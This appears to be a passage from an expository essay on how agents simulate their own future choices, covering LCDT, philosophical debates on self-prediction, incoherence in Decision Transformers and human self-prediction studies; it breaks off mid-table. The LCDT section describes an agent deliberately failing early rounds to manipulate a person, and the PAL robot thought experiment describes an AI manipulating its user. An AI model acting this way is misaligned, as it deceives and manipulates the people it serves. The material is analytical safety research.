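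*LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory* takes the separation further and makes it exact. LCDT stands for "lonely causal decision theory". Like ordinary causal decision theory, it uses a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, and it evaluates an action by setting that action in the diagram and following the arrows. Because the agent sets its action instead of conditioning on it, it never divides by the action's probability. But before evaluating any action, an LCDT agent finds every path from its present decision to another decision, whether somebody else's or its own later one, and deletes the last arrow in each path. It then treats those other decisions as having fixed probabilities that its present action cannot change.

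The essay proposes LCDT as a way to stop AI systems from deceiving people. In one of its test problems, an agent earns a reward in each round for copying a person's choice. If it gets every early round wrong, the person will copy the agent in the last round, which makes the last reward certain. An ordinary causal agent fails the early rounds on purpose. An LCDT agent assumes its early answers cannot influence the person or its own later choices, so it copies correctly throughout.

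LCDT has a serious drawback, as the essay acknowledges. An LCDT agent would not ask a person to open a door, because it does not believe that asking could affect the person's decision. The theory also needs a model in which every decision-maker is labelled as an agent. If the model represents a person as a mass of nerve cells with no such label, LCDT does not cut the causal link to that person's decision and gives no protection.

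The loss is just as serious for planning. Suppose a morning run is worth 10 to someone and she gets up for it four times in ten. She could agree to pay a friend 5 whenever she stays in bed, which would raise her chance of getting up to 0.9 and the average value of her mornings from 4 to 8.5. If she reasoned by LCDT with a fixed probability of 0.4, she would value the agreement at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 5 = 1 and refuse it, because she could count the penalty but not its influence on her later self.

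### The claim that deliberation crowds out prediction

Philosophers have raised a similar difficulty. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi argued that someone deciding what to do should not assign probabilities to her own options, a view Levi sums up in the slogan that deliberation crowds out prediction. Rabinowicz (2002), in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, distinguishes a weak thesis, that a person making a choice gives none of her options a probability of zero or one, from a strong thesis, that she gives them no probabilities at all.

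Spohn's main argument is about bets. Decision theorists often measure someone's probability for an event by the odds at which she would bet on it. Suppose a woman prefers staying in to going for a run by 4 units. She is offered a bet that costs 10 and pays back 15 if she runs. The net gain of 5 outweighs her reluctance, so she buys the bet and runs. A second bet costs 4 and pays back 6 if she runs. The gain is only 2, so she refuses and stays in. The ratio of price to payment is two thirds in both cases, so she would treat the bets alike if she were betting on the basis of a probability. Spohn concludes that she has no probability for running.

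Rabinowicz replies that the argument assumes she is certain to run once she has bet on it. If she has doubts, she may reasonably refuse a bet that could cost her 10. If she is certain, she has the kind of belief about her own choice that even the weak thesis forbids. He accepts a more careful version, in which the offer of a bet changes how likely she is to run, so her response cannot measure the probability she had before. But he thinks this shows only that bets are a poor way to measure her probability in this case. He suggests that she instead agree on a price for the bet without knowing whether she will have to buy it or sell it, which gives her no extra motive to run or to stay in. If she is cautious, she will agree only when the price matches her probability. He admits that such conditions hardly ever arise.

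*Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction* (Levi, 2007) defends a different argument. Suppose the woman prefers to run. If she can combine running with a bet on it, she should be willing to pay any price up to the full prize, because she can guarantee that she wins. Her betting rate is then 1, which means she is certain that she will run. By the weak thesis, an option she is certain not to take is not open to her, so running is her only option and there are no others for rules of rational choice to exclude. Levi does not say that she would contradict herself by giving her options probabilities. He allows her to have them as long as she never uses them to work out expected values, but he thinks they are then useless.

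Rabinowicz objects that being willing to run and bet does not imply being willing to bet. A driver stuck behind a slow lorry may be happy to swerve and accelerate, yet not want to accelerate if he might fail to swerve. Levi answers that if "run and bet" is one of the agent's options, she can choose it, and no doubt remains about whether she will run. This is a fair reply for an agent whose choices always determine what it does. But it assumes this certainty in describing the case, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts that people are like this.

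Assigning probabilities to one's own options may also be useful. Rabinowicz suggests that a person can save effort by giving little thought to an unattractive option that she is unlikely to choose. These probabilities also help explain why people sometimes cannot settle on a choice. In Death in Damascus, a man must choose between staying in Damascus and fleeing to Aleppo, and he knows that Death has predicted his choice and will be waiting in the predicted city. As he leans towards Aleppo, he becomes more confident that Death is there, so Damascus looks safer, and the reverse happens as he leans back.

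The philosopher Jim Joyce goes further in holding that deliberation requires self-prediction. *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction* (Liu and Price, 2019) sets out his view. Joyce agrees that "I will probably do this, so I should" is always a bad argument. He therefore keeps the probability of an act out of the calculation of any act's value, but still lets the person assign one. He thinks that as a person deliberates, her confidence that she will choose an option rises and falls with how good it looks, and that this confidence tends to be self-fulfilling. In his view, she is therefore entitled to ignore earlier evidence about what she is likely to do. Liu and Price argue that Joyce and Levi mostly disagree about words. Joyce counts an intention that is still forming as a kind of belief, while the tradition Levi follows does not. Both hold that evidence about a person's habits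 does not settle a choice she is still making.

Joyce's restriction also explains what goes wrong in the five-and-ten problem. The low value the agent assigns to taking the ten depends on its taking the five, so its prediction of its own action has affected how it values an alternative. Recognising this error doesn't fix the agent, which still needs another way to work out what would happen if it took the ten. A causal decision theorist can use a causal diagram that already marks the agent's action as something to vary, but an agent that is part of its own model must first construct that diagram.

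Hájek (2016), in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, rejects the thesis that people cannot assign probabilities to their own actions while deliberating. If it were true, people would have gaps in their probabilities whenever they deliberated, and he argues that such gaps threaten basic parts of probability theory, including the usual definition of conditional probability as a ratio. Treating conditional probabilities as basic, as the philosopher Frank Ramsey did in the 1920s, avoids part of this problem. Ramsey thought a person could believe to some degree that q would follow if she did p, without any definite belief about whether she would do p.

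Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, describes cases in which being certain of a decision does not interfere with making it. A woman pays neuroscientists to make sure that she decides to go for a walk every morning at 7.30. One wet morning she looks at her coffee and decides to stay on the couch, while remaining confident that they will change her mind. At 7.30 she decides she may as well go, and goes. She predicted this decision throughout but still had to make it. Hieronymi distinguishes an outcome that is certain from one that a person's decisions cannot affect. If someone has a 30 per cent chance of developing a genetic disease whatever she does, the outcome is uncertain but she has nothing to decide about it. Someone who is sure she will marry her partner still has a decision to make, because the wedding depends on it. This distinction seems right, and it also applies to the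 person who knows she will take the ten. She can be certain of her choice and still choose well, provided that her certainty does not distort her view of the five.

### Present choices and later ones

If the thesis covered later choices, it would rule out most planning by self-projection. Levi restricts it to the choice a person is making now, and thinks she can predict her choices at other times just as she predicts other people's. Joyce limits the freedom to ignore evidence in the same way. Ramsey also allowed that a person can ask whether she will be able to keep something up, but only by "dissociating one's future self". According to Rabinowicz, Spohn has considered extending the strong thesis to future actions, and Frederic Schick has suggested extending the weak one.

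The restriction is harder to maintain than it looks, because present and later choices are linked. Suppose a woman will get up at six with probability 0.6 if she sets the early alarm and 0.1 if she sets the late one. If she also says that her overall chance of getting up at six is 0.35, she has committed herself to a probability for the choice in front of her:

P(early alarm) = (0.35 − 0.1) / (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.5

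As Rabinowicz points out, the strong thesis must therefore also rule out the overall figure of 0.35. But it allows the two conditional figures, which are all she needs to compare the alarms. She can estimate how likely she is to get up after setting each one without estimating how likely she is to set it. Similarly, the value Q(h, a) in reinforcement learning takes the action a as given.

Even on Levi's version, a planner cannot choose "set the early alarm and get up when it rings" as a single option tonight, because getting up is not yet hers to choose. She can choose to set the alarm, but she can only predict whether she will get up.

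Resolutions are the awkward case because they concern both the present and the future. In *Deliberation and prediction*, Vavova discusses the philosopher Berislav Marušić's example of someone who has kept 30 per cent of her exercise resolutions and is wondering whether to train for a marathon. In a second version, she would certainly train but has a 30 per cent chance of winning a place in a lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds in both cases. Vavova thinks the runner should view them differently, since keeping up the training is up to her and winning the lottery is not. If she treats her own persistence as a lottery, she may bring about the failure she predicts. But she can still learn from her record that the training will be hard and that she had better find some support, much as a smoker should know how often people fail when they try to quit without help. On this view, deliberating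 about an action makes it harder to predict but doesn't rule out predicting it. This position is sensible, but it doesn't specify what probability the runner should use when deciding whether to pay a non-refundable entry fee, and 30 per cent seems right for that purpose.

### Where prediction and decision agree

The runner's forecast may affect how she trains. Suppose that if she thinks she will probably keep going, she trains properly and succeeds nine times in ten, but if she thinks she will probably give up, she trains half-heartedly and succeeds two times in ten. A forecast of 0.6 would then be wrong, because believing it would lead to a success rate of 0.9. A forecast of 0.4 would also be wrong, because it would lead to a rate of 0.2. Only 0.9 and 0.2 are fixed points, meaning forecasts that are accurate when she believes them.

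*On decision-prediction fixed points*, a short online essay, proposes that for an agent that models itself well enough, predicting an action and deciding on it amount to the same thing. The essay connects this with Löb's theorem, by which an agent that can prove "if I come to believe this, it will be true" must eventually believe it. There may be many of these self-fulfilling beliefs, or fixed points, and they may conflict. The essay gives the example of self-confidence: people who think they can improve tend to work at it, and people who think they can't tend not to. It advises choosing the most productive fixed point. Joyce and David Velleman, a philosopher whose work he draws on, likewise hold that if either of two beliefs would make itself true, a person may adopt whichever she likes.

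Readers of the essay reasonably objected that someone can predict her own behaviour perfectly and still wish she behaved differently. A woman who expects to stay in bed, and does, is at a fixed point she does not want to be at. Predictions at better and worse fixed points are equally accurate, so accuracy gives no reason to choose the better one. In the five-and-ten problem, "I take the five" is a fixed point for the proof-searching agent, and its prediction is correct. To prefer the ten, the agent would have to compare what happens at each fixed point, including those it will not reach, which is the same difficulty it had at the start. Similarly, a person's earlier and later selves can settle into expectations that serve neither of them.

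Other people can exploit the fact that there are several fixed points. Suppose a reliable predictor tells the agent which bill it will take, and the agent tends to do what the predictor says it will. Either announcement would come true, so a predictor who wants to keep the larger bill will say that the agent will take the five. Demski and Garrabrant observe that the agent still has some control, because it determines how it would respond to each announcement. If it would always do the opposite, no announcement could be correct, and an accurate predictor would have to keep quiet. If it would take the ten whatever it heard, the predictor could only be correct by announcing the ten.

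## How the simulated agent comes to differ from the real one

A planner can have an excellent predictive model and still simulate herself wrongly. She may have learned the model by watching people who choose differently from her. She may treat an action she has only imagined as evidence about the world. Or her simulated self may work out that the scene is imaginary and behave oddly.

### A simulation that runs the wrong policy

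Predictor-policy incoherence occurs when an agent chooses its present action as if a different, usually less competent, agent were going to choose its later ones. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* to describe agents built from predictive models. Such a model learns from records of many different agents' behaviour. To turn it into an agent, an engineer gives it the current record, labelled as ending in success, and the agent takes the action the model predicts. The Decision Transformer is a well-known example.

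The main example is a three-round game in which the player picks a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. A heart in the first round wins half the time, whatever the player does afterwards. Every other sequence loses, so the best strategy is to play three diamonds.

Suppose the model has learned from players who pick every card at random. A player who starts with a diamond wins only by picking two more, which happens one time in four. A player who starts with a heart wins one time in two. By Bayes' rule, the share of winners who started with a diamond is

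P(diamond first | win) = (1/2 × 1/4) / (1/2 × 1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/3

The agent therefore starts with a diamond, the better card, only one time in three. Once it has done so, it always plays two more, because no winning record has a heart after an opening diamond. Starting with a diamond would therefore win every time. The agent treats it as winning only one time in four, because the simulated player, like the players in the records, drops the plan in the other three games. This is a false alarm, since the real agent would never drop the plan.

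More data would not help, since one third is correct for what the model is estimating, which is how likely an action is to lead to success if later choices resemble those in the records. The agent needs to know which action leads to success when it makes the later choices itself. Karwowski and Douglas (2025) draw this distinction in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*.

### Retraining on one's own behaviour

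One remedy is to let the agent play, record what happens, and train the model again on those records. Each time the model is conditioned on winning, the odds of starting with a diamond change according to how often each opening card wins:

new odds = old odds × P(win | diamond first) / P(win | heart first)

Random players are equally likely to open with a diamond or not, so the odds of a diamond opening are 1:1. They win 1/4 of the time after a diamond and 1/2 of the time otherwise, so the first round of conditioning on a win halves the odds to 1:2. From then on, the agent always follows a diamond with two more, which raises the chance of winning after a diamond to 1. The chance otherwise is still 1/2, so each later round of retraining doubles the odds.

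| Player | Odds of diamond to heart | Chance of starting with a diamond | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random players in the records | 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Agent before retraining | 1:2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| After one round | 1:1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| After two rounds | 2:1 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| After three rounds | 4:1 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

After ten rounds the odds are 512:1. The odds shift more slowly when the options are closer in value. In an example from Karwowski and Douglas, an agent chooses between a ridge trail and a forest trail, each of which later forks. One branch of the ridge trail guarantees success and the other ends in a chasm. Either branch of the forest trail gives a three in four chance of success. An agent that chose at random at the fork would succeed half the time on the ridge, so the agent at first prefers the forest by 3:2. It would actually never take the branch to the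 chasm, so its chance of success on the ridge is 1. Each round of retraining multiplies the odds of the ridge by only 4/3, so the agent needs two rounds before it prefers the ridge.

Douglas and colleagues prove that repeated retraining leads to an optimal policy. Their proof works backwards from the final action. Nothing the agent does later can affect how well that action turns out, so retraining steadily replaces worse final actions with the best ones. Once that has happened, what the agent does after the second-to-last action no longer changes, so the same argument applies to that action.

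The theorem assumes a finite number of steps, situations and actions, and an all-or-nothing reward that arrives only at the end. The model must also learn each new set of records perfectly, and the original policy must give every action some probability in every situation, because the update multiplies probabilities and so leaves a zero at zero. An agent that always took the more promising card would start every game with a heart. Its new records would contain no diamonds, so it would go on winning half its games however often it retrained. The agent in the table avoids this because it still starts with a diamond one time in three. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, study essentially the same update for a wider range of rewards. They also prove that it reaches an optimum if learning is exact, and they note that a policy stops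 changing once it becomes deterministic.

Chance also causes problems for systems that aim at a particular score. Suppose a safe option always pays 10 and a lottery ticket pays 100 one time in a hundred. Every recorded score of 100 came from a ticket, so an agent told to score 100 will buy one, although tickets pay only 1 on average. *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) analyses a family of methods that retrain agents on the results they actually achieved, including a version of the Decision Transformer. These methods find the best policy when actions have fully predictable effects, and come close to it when chance plays a small enough part. In other environments, a tiny change in the probabilities can change the agent's performance abruptly. The analysis does not cover errors caused by limited data or by a network that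 cannot represent the right answer.

Douglas and colleagues tested retraining using noughts and crosses. They trained a small Decision Transformer on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and had it play an opponent who moved at random. They then fine-tuned it on 10,000 of its own games, and repeated this once with new games. The table gives averages over four repetitions, with a win scoring 1 and a draw 0.5. Incoherence is the distance between the model's predictions of its own actions with and without the information that it will win. A fully coherent agent would have zero incoherence, because that information would not change its predictions.

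| | Score when moving first | Score when moving second | Incoherence when moving first | Incoherence when moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.7125 | 0.6150 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| After one round | 0.8225 | 0.6775 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| After two rounds | 0.8325 | 0.6825 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The agent played better after each round, but its incoherence fell and then rose again. This is consistent with the theorem, which guarantees only that incoherence disappears in the limit, but it means the experiment gives little evidence about why the agent improved. The agent had trained on games from a player that was already better than random, which could have helped in ways other than reducing incoherence.

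Karwowski and Douglas later revised the measure so that it compares a policy's choices with those that look best given the results the policy itself would go on to get. Under this definition an agent can be coherent and still choose badly. They tested it on 140 randomly generated decision problems with between 4 and 122 situations each. Incoherence tended to be higher in problems where assuming random later choices would lead an agent to the wrong action now, but the correlation was only about 0.4. When they retrained the agents four times, success rose as incoherence fell, with an average correlation of 0.98. They also proved that no round of retraining makes the agent worse on average. All these problems were small enough to solve exactly, and nobody has yet shown how much incoherence a full-scale language model has.

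Developers already train AI assistants on their own outputs, so Douglas and colleagues expect the problem to fade as that training continues. They also suggest that developers might sometimes deliberately leave the problem unfixed, since a system that acts as if it will bungle long plans will tend to avoid them.

### Treating one's own actions as evidence

Suppose a woman takes an umbrella only when the forecast is bad. Her records show that it nearly always rains on days when she carries one. If she imagines taking an umbrella tomorrow without having seen the forecast, and goes by her records, she will predict rain, because she is treating an imagined action as evidence of a bad forecast.

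Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this an auto-suggestive delusion. Douglas and colleagues explain it with a stock trader who can tell whether a share is about to rise or fall. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall, and always makes a profit. A model learns from records of her trades, but the records leave out the information she used to predict the price. If rises and falls are equally common, the model predicts that she is equally likely to buy or sell, and that she will profit either way. These are correct predictions about her.

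The trouble starts when the model's predictions drive an agent of its own. The agent has no inside knowledge, so in effect it tosses a coin. Suppose the coin says "buy". When the expert buys, the share is certain to rise, so the model predicts a profit with probability 1. But the agent's coin has no connection with the share price:

P(profit | the expert buys) = 1

P(profit | the agent buys by coin toss) = P(the share rises) = 1/2

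The trader expects a profit whatever it does, but it makes a loss half the time. This delusion makes it too optimistic about the world, unlike predictor-policy incoherence, which made the card player too pessimistic about its later choices.

Ortega and colleagues solve the problem by treating the agent's own actions as interventions. The agent treats its action as set from outside, and therefore not as evidence about earlier hidden facts, and learns only from what happens next. They compare this with a theory about why people cannot tickle themselves, in which the brain sends a copy of each movement command to the senses so that the movement does not register as an outside event.

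An example with five slot machines demonstrates the difference. One pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. An expert picks the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. The agent imitates this expert without knowing which machine is best. Suppose the agent picks machine 3 and wins nothing.

| Probability that machine 3 is best | Own pick treated as the expert's | Own pick treated as an intervention |
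|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| After picking it | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| After winning nothing | 0.33 | 0.08 |

In the middle column, the agent is more confident in the machine after losing on it than before trying it. It is therefore likely to pick the machine again, which will raise its confidence further. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty rounds for each method. Agents that treated their own picks as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of the three runs, while those that treated them as interventions were mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. Six runs are very few, but the arithmetic shows why the first method fails.

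An agent can sometimes learn from its own actions as well as from their effects. In the earlier example of the shared project, an agent can learn about a colleague from its own work if the same training shaped both. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but never from the actions themselves. This is right when the agent's choice is independent of the hidden fact, as a coin toss is independent of a share price, but not in general. So an agent needs to know what caused its action before it can decide what the action is evidence for.

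Language models have a version of this problem because they read their own earlier words as part of the text they are continuing. In an example from Douglas and colleagues, a model is unsure who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once that name is in the text, the model continues as though the guess were well founded, because in the training data, people who named an author usually had a reason to. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the text already makes the answer clear, and large when it is ambiguous.

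Ortega and colleagues propose training in which the agent acts, and an expert who can see the hidden facts then reveals what he would have done in its place. Douglas and colleagues show that the agent can do without the expert if it retrains on its own actions and their real outcomes. The trader's new records would contain purchases followed by losses, and the model would learn that its purchases pay off half the time. The retraining data must include real outcomes. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's output goes back into its training data with nothing to show which statements were false, retraining will confirm the delusions.

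In a second experiment, Douglas and colleagues trained a model to open a padlock with 15 switches by flipping one switch per turn. Ten digits of the code were the same in every game and the other five changed. The model could learn the ten fixed digits but could only guess the rest. The experts in the training data knew the whole code and set every switch correctly, so the model also learned to expect the lock to open once it had flipped the last few switches.

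Fine-tuning the model on its own games made it much better at forecasting its failures. Its delusion score, which measures how far its forecast that the lock will open lies from the true probability, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. The share of locks it opened rose only slightly, from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent. The expert games were still valuable, because a model trained only on random moves opened 0.05 per cent of the locks.

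More recent work treats the delusion as one case of a wider problem with hidden causes. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) compares it with a standard example from self-driving cars, in which a system that learns from human drivers, and whose input includes the dashboard, may learn to brake whenever the brake light is already on. *Do-JEPA* (2026) makes a similar point about world models. A planner needs to predict what would happen if it took a certain action, but the model has learned what happened next in recorded data. If a hidden cause affected both the recorded actions and their results, the model can wrongly attribute the results to the actions and still predict the records well. Testing it on more records of the same kind will not reveal the error.

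### When the simulated person notices the simulation

A planner's simulation often includes other people, and an accurate copy of a person may reason about its own situation. The simulation epiphany problem is a thought experiment about this. Dave asks his robot butler, PAL, to fetch him a coffee. Before setting off, PAL simulates a short route, A, and a longer one, B, and includes Dave in the simulation so that it can avoid bumping into him.

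Dave knows that PAL always takes route A and has never made a mistake. When the simulated Dave sees PAL taking route B, he concludes that he must be in a simulation PAL is running to find out what would happen if it took B. He is happy to have found his purpose, so he picks PAL up and runs with it to the coffee machine. PAL therefore calculates that B is faster and takes it, leaving the real Dave wondering why PAL is acting so stupidly.

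On this account, PAL has made a prediction error and should correct its model of Dave. More alarmingly, PAL could instead reduce the error by changing Dave, trying to persuade him that he lives in a simulation. This would mainly be a danger if PAL could not update its model, or if changing people were easier than changing its predictions.

But the simulation may be accurate. The real Dave knows everything the simulated Dave knows and sees the same thing, so he would then reach the same conclusion and carry PAL to the kitchen. PAL would have found a way to manipulate him. PAL's designers could penalise any plan that relies on Dave reaching such a conclusion, but PAL would then have a reason to manipulate him into never reaching one. The trick might also work only once, since Dave would notice afterwards that he still existed. If he had read about the trick in the manual, he would suspect it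 as soon as he saw PAL on route B. PAL would predict his suspicion, he would allow for that prediction, and so on with no obvious end.

The simulated Dave's reasoning is also weaker than it looks. Suppose PAL simulates route B once before every trip and then actually takes it with probability q. For every simulated Dave who sees PAL on route B, there are on average q real ones. If Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of them, the probability that he is simulated is 1 / (1 + q). This is close to 1 if PAL almost never takes route B. But if the simulated Dave helps PAL because he has concluded he is simulated, and his help leads PAL to choose B every time, then q is 1 and the probability is only one half.

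Another diagnosis relates the story to the five-and-ten problem. The simulated Dave knows that PAL takes route A, which conflicts with the supposition that it takes route B. PAL could avoid the conflict by erasing that knowledge from the simulated Dave before running the simulation. But the real Dave would still have it. He might be surprised to see PAL on route B and stop in the corridor to stare, making PAL more likely to run into him, and the simulated Dave would not show this surprise. It would also be strange if PAL could plan better by making its picture of Dave less accurate.

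The objection seems right about anything the real Dave would know if PAL took route B. The simulation should include his memory of PAL's habits and whatever he would conclude from it. PAL should remove only what the real Dave would not have. In another version of the story, the simulated Dave notices that everything around him is made of polygons in five colours. The real Dave will never see that, so any conclusion the simulated Dave draws from it is a prediction error. PAL can correct this error by making the scenery more realistic or by preventing the simulated Dave from noticing the polygons.

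The same test applies to people who imagine their own future. A man who imagines turning down a drink at a party knows that no drink is in front of him and may find it easy to refuse. He will not have that knowledge at the party, so it should not affect how his imagined self behaves.

### Errors that build up over a rollout

Even small errors can ruin a long simulation, because a rollout uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. A model that predicts each step correctly 95 per cent of the time and cannot recover from a mistake will get a whole twenty-step rollout right only 36 per cent of the time.

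How fast errors grow depends on what is being simulated. If a model misjudges a position by one centimetre at every step, always in the same direction, and earlier errors carry over unchanged, it is 10 centimetres out after ten steps. If each step also enlarges the existing error by a fifth, it is 26 centimetres out, and if each step shrinks that error by a fifth, it is only about 4.5 centimetres out. Someone with a firm routine is like the last case. She may stay up later than she predicted on Tuesday, but she will be back on schedule by Thursday, so her forecast of the weekend can still be right.

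Testing a model one step at a time can hide these differences. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026) compares several models that predict the consequences of actions. Random noise in the data would give even a perfect model an average error above 0.02, and in one set of tests every model had an average error between 0.030 and 0.046. The paper therefore evaluates the models by how far their whole rollouts diverge from actual events.

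A rollout that has gone wrong may also reach situations that never occur in reality. Ordinary training corrects a model's predictions only for situations the agent has met, so its errors in these imagined situations remain. *Learning Through Simulation* (Aronowitz and Lombrozo, 2020) describes hallucinated replay, a method Talvitie introduced in 2014 to address this problem.

Suppose a model predicts that a woman will be sitting on the edge of her bed nine minutes after her alarm rings, and out running nine minutes after that. In fact, she is lying down at the first point and asleep at the second. Ordinary training teaches the model that lying down follows the alarm and that sleep follows lying down. Hallucinated replay also trains the model to start from its mistaken prediction, that she is sitting on the edge of the bed, and predict what really happened next, that she was asleep. If a later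 rollout makes the same early mistake, its next prediction may still be correct.

The third correction teaches the model something false about people who really are sitting on the edge of their beds. It is useful only because this model tends to simulate her sitting up when she is not. Aronowitz and Lombrozo say that hallucinated replay helps most where the basic structure of the model is wrong and adjusting its numbers will not be enough, and that it is not better everywhere.

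### False alarms that nobody corrects

Remedies that rely on real outcomes only work if the agent acts in the situation it has misjudged. Suppose PAL wrongly predicts that Dave will have an epiphany on route B and attack PAL, so it takes route A. Like the woman who sets her alarm for seven, it never finds out that its prediction was wrong.

A planner who tries only the plans she expects to succeed becomes too pessimistic, even if she starts out unbiased. Suppose her forecasts are wrong about twenty plans, too hopeful about ten and too pessimistic about the other ten. She tries the first ten, fails, and corrects her forecasts. She avoids the other ten, so her forecasts about them stay too pessimistic.

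She may also take the absence of trouble as a sign that her caution is working, though she would have seen no trouble either way. Retraining on her own behaviour will not help, because her records contain no examples of the plans she avoids.

PAL could correct its mistake by occasionally taking route B. If the manual mentioned these trips, the real Dave would also have less reason to think he was simulated when he saw one. The trips are harder to justify when PAL fears an attack than when it fears a wasted morning, but it may need very few. For example, PAL might assign probability 0.9 to Dave attacking nine times in ten on route B, and 0.1 to him never attacking there. One peaceful trip would lower the 0.9 to 0.47, and a second would lower it to 0.08.

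## How accurately people simulate their own behaviour

The woman who always sets the late alarm never finds out whether she would have got up at six. Researchers can test such predictions by asking people to predict a choice and then putting people in that situation, whatever the prediction was. Their results are mixed. People can reproduce fine details of how they would think if they lacked a piece of information they have, but they misjudge whether they will buy a flower for charity.

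### Pretending not to know

In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) asked 1,001 adults to play a game as if they did not know the solution. Five hundred played a version of Battleship, in which one ship of three squares and two ships of two squares are hidden in a grid of 25. The player clicks on squares until she has found all the ships. The other 501 played Hangman, guessing the letters of a hidden word from its length and its category, such as "a fruit".

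Each person played five ordinary games and five in which the solution stayed on the screen. When the solution was visible, they earned a bonus for playing as if they could not see it, so for each guess they had to work out what they would have done without it and how long they would have taken.

| | Real games | Pretend games |
|---|---|---|
| Battleship: average number of clicks | 16.05 | 15.83 |
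| Hangman: average number of wrong letters | 1.94 | 2.80 |
| Battleship: clicks next to a finished two-square ship, three-square ship not yet found | 52% | 22% |
| The same, three-square ship already found | 4% | 4% |
| Battleship: variation in misses between one player's games (standard deviation) | 2.60 | 1.61 |
| Hangman: the same | 2.65 | 1.53 |

The third and fourth rows are the most informative. A real player who has hit two squares in a row may have found a whole small ship or part of the large one, so she often clicks the next square to check. If she has already found the large ship, she has no reason to check. Pretenders knew exactly what they had hit, so they never needed to check. They still did, but only when a real player would have had a reason to, and less often than real players did.

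In Hangman, pretenders made about one more wrong guess than real players, but the order of words by difficulty was almost the same in pretend and real games (a rank correlation of 0.97). Real players slowed down after a hit and were slowest when moderately uncertain, and pretenders roughly matched this timing. When players later watched replays and tried to tell the pretend games from the real ones, they were right 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than guessing.

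A simple statistical classifier did better, at 72 per cent for Battleship and 60 per cent for Hangman, because pretend games differed detectably from real ones. Battleship pretenders exaggerated how much faster players move after a hit. Real players were about a tenth of a second faster on hits than on misses, while pretenders were three tenths faster. Hangman pretenders did not exaggerate in this way. Pretend games also varied too little, with fewer very lucky or unlucky games, and Hangman pretenders tended to open with the same letter whatever the category.

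Mazor and colleagues use these traces to decide between two explanations. Pretenders might have put the solution out of mind and then thought as they normally would, or they might have run a simplified model of their own thinking that exaggerates the obvious features and leaves out the rest. Under the first explanation, knowledge of the solution would probably still have influenced their play, and because every game had a different solution, this should have made the games more varied. The games were less varied, so Mazor and colleagues conclude that pretenders used a simplified model. They cannot fully rule out the first explanation, but their main findings hold when they exclude the 42 players who said they had tried to ignore the solution.

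It is less clear that players were modelling themselves. The bonus depended on a player's game resembling other people's, so she could have imagined a typical player instead of herself. Avoiding unusual games would then have been a sensible way to look convincing, as Mazor and colleagues acknowledge.

People can fail to predict which ideas will occur to them, and this matters particularly for planning. Some players took over a half-finished game in which the word was a six-letter fruit with an A in second, fourth and sixth place. Of those who did not know the answer, 90 per cent guessed B or N, the missing letters of BANANA. Pretenders who knew that the answer was BANANA guessed B or N 78 per cent of the time, compared with 29 per cent for those who knew that it was PAPAYA. Many in the PAPAYA group realised that their word would be hard to guess and avoided the letter P, but they failed to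 predict that they would have thought of BANANA. Mazor and colleagues suggest that people can observe themselves weighing up ideas but not the process that brings ideas to mind. If that is right, a woman who plans to run at six may correctly simulate how she will weigh the run against a cold floor, but fail to foresee an excuse that occurs to her only then.

### Expecting mistakes that never come

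People did much worse on a task that looks far easier. In *Noisy Foresight*, Chakraborty and Kendall (2022) gave 249 Americans twenty versions of a two-step investment decision. In one version, the investor starts with a dollar and can cash in any part of it immediately for $1.50 per dollar. The rest will later offer either a high return of $2.20 per dollar or a low return, with equal chances. Once she sees which return she has been offered, she can accept it or take $1 per dollar instead.

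The low return was $0, $0.30, $0.70 or $1. An investor who can have $1 has no reason to accept less, so money left in is worth either $2.20 or $1, whatever the low return is. An investor who foresees her own second choice will therefore ignore the low return.

About 60 per cent of participants invested less, on average, when the low return was below the fallback, even though they would never accept that return. Few participants were confused when the second step came. Chakraborty and Kendall left out the roughly 15 per cent who took the smaller amount more than twice, and the remaining 214 almost always chose correctly. Carelessness doesn't explain the result either. In a separate task, 44 per cent of participants put everything into a lottery that could not pay less than cashing in, as an attentive person should. Close to 90 per cent of this group reacted to the irrelevant return. In a comparable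 set of problems, they invested 75 cents on average when the low return equalled the fallback and 49 cents when it was zero.

These are false alarms, because the simulated investor sometimes accepts the bad return while the real one turns it down. Unlike the woman with the late alarm, these participants kept reaching the second step and choosing correctly, so they had evidence of how they actually behave. People can also fail to use such evidence. The participants' investments did not rise over the twenty rounds, and only about 3 per cent of participants showed a statistically significant improvement.

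Experience helps in some settings. In *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2026) found that game-show contestants looked too few steps ahead, but their choices improved over the years. Those contestants had to think mainly about what their rivals would do, so the result does not show that people learn to predict their own behaviour.

The model that best fitted the investors' choices is called the "noisy self". It assumes that a person expects to make mistakes later, and expects more of them when the options are close in value:

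expected chance of a mistake = 1 / (1 + e^(νd))

Here d is how much better the right option is, and ν measures how strongly she expects her later self to respond to that difference. She expects to choose either option with equal probability if ν is zero, and to make no mistakes if ν is very large. The table assumes ν = 2 and an investor who cares only about the average payment and must leave in either the whole dollar or nothing.

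| | Low return is $1 | Low return is $0 |
|---|---|---|
| What she expects to get if the return is high | $2.10 | $2.10 |
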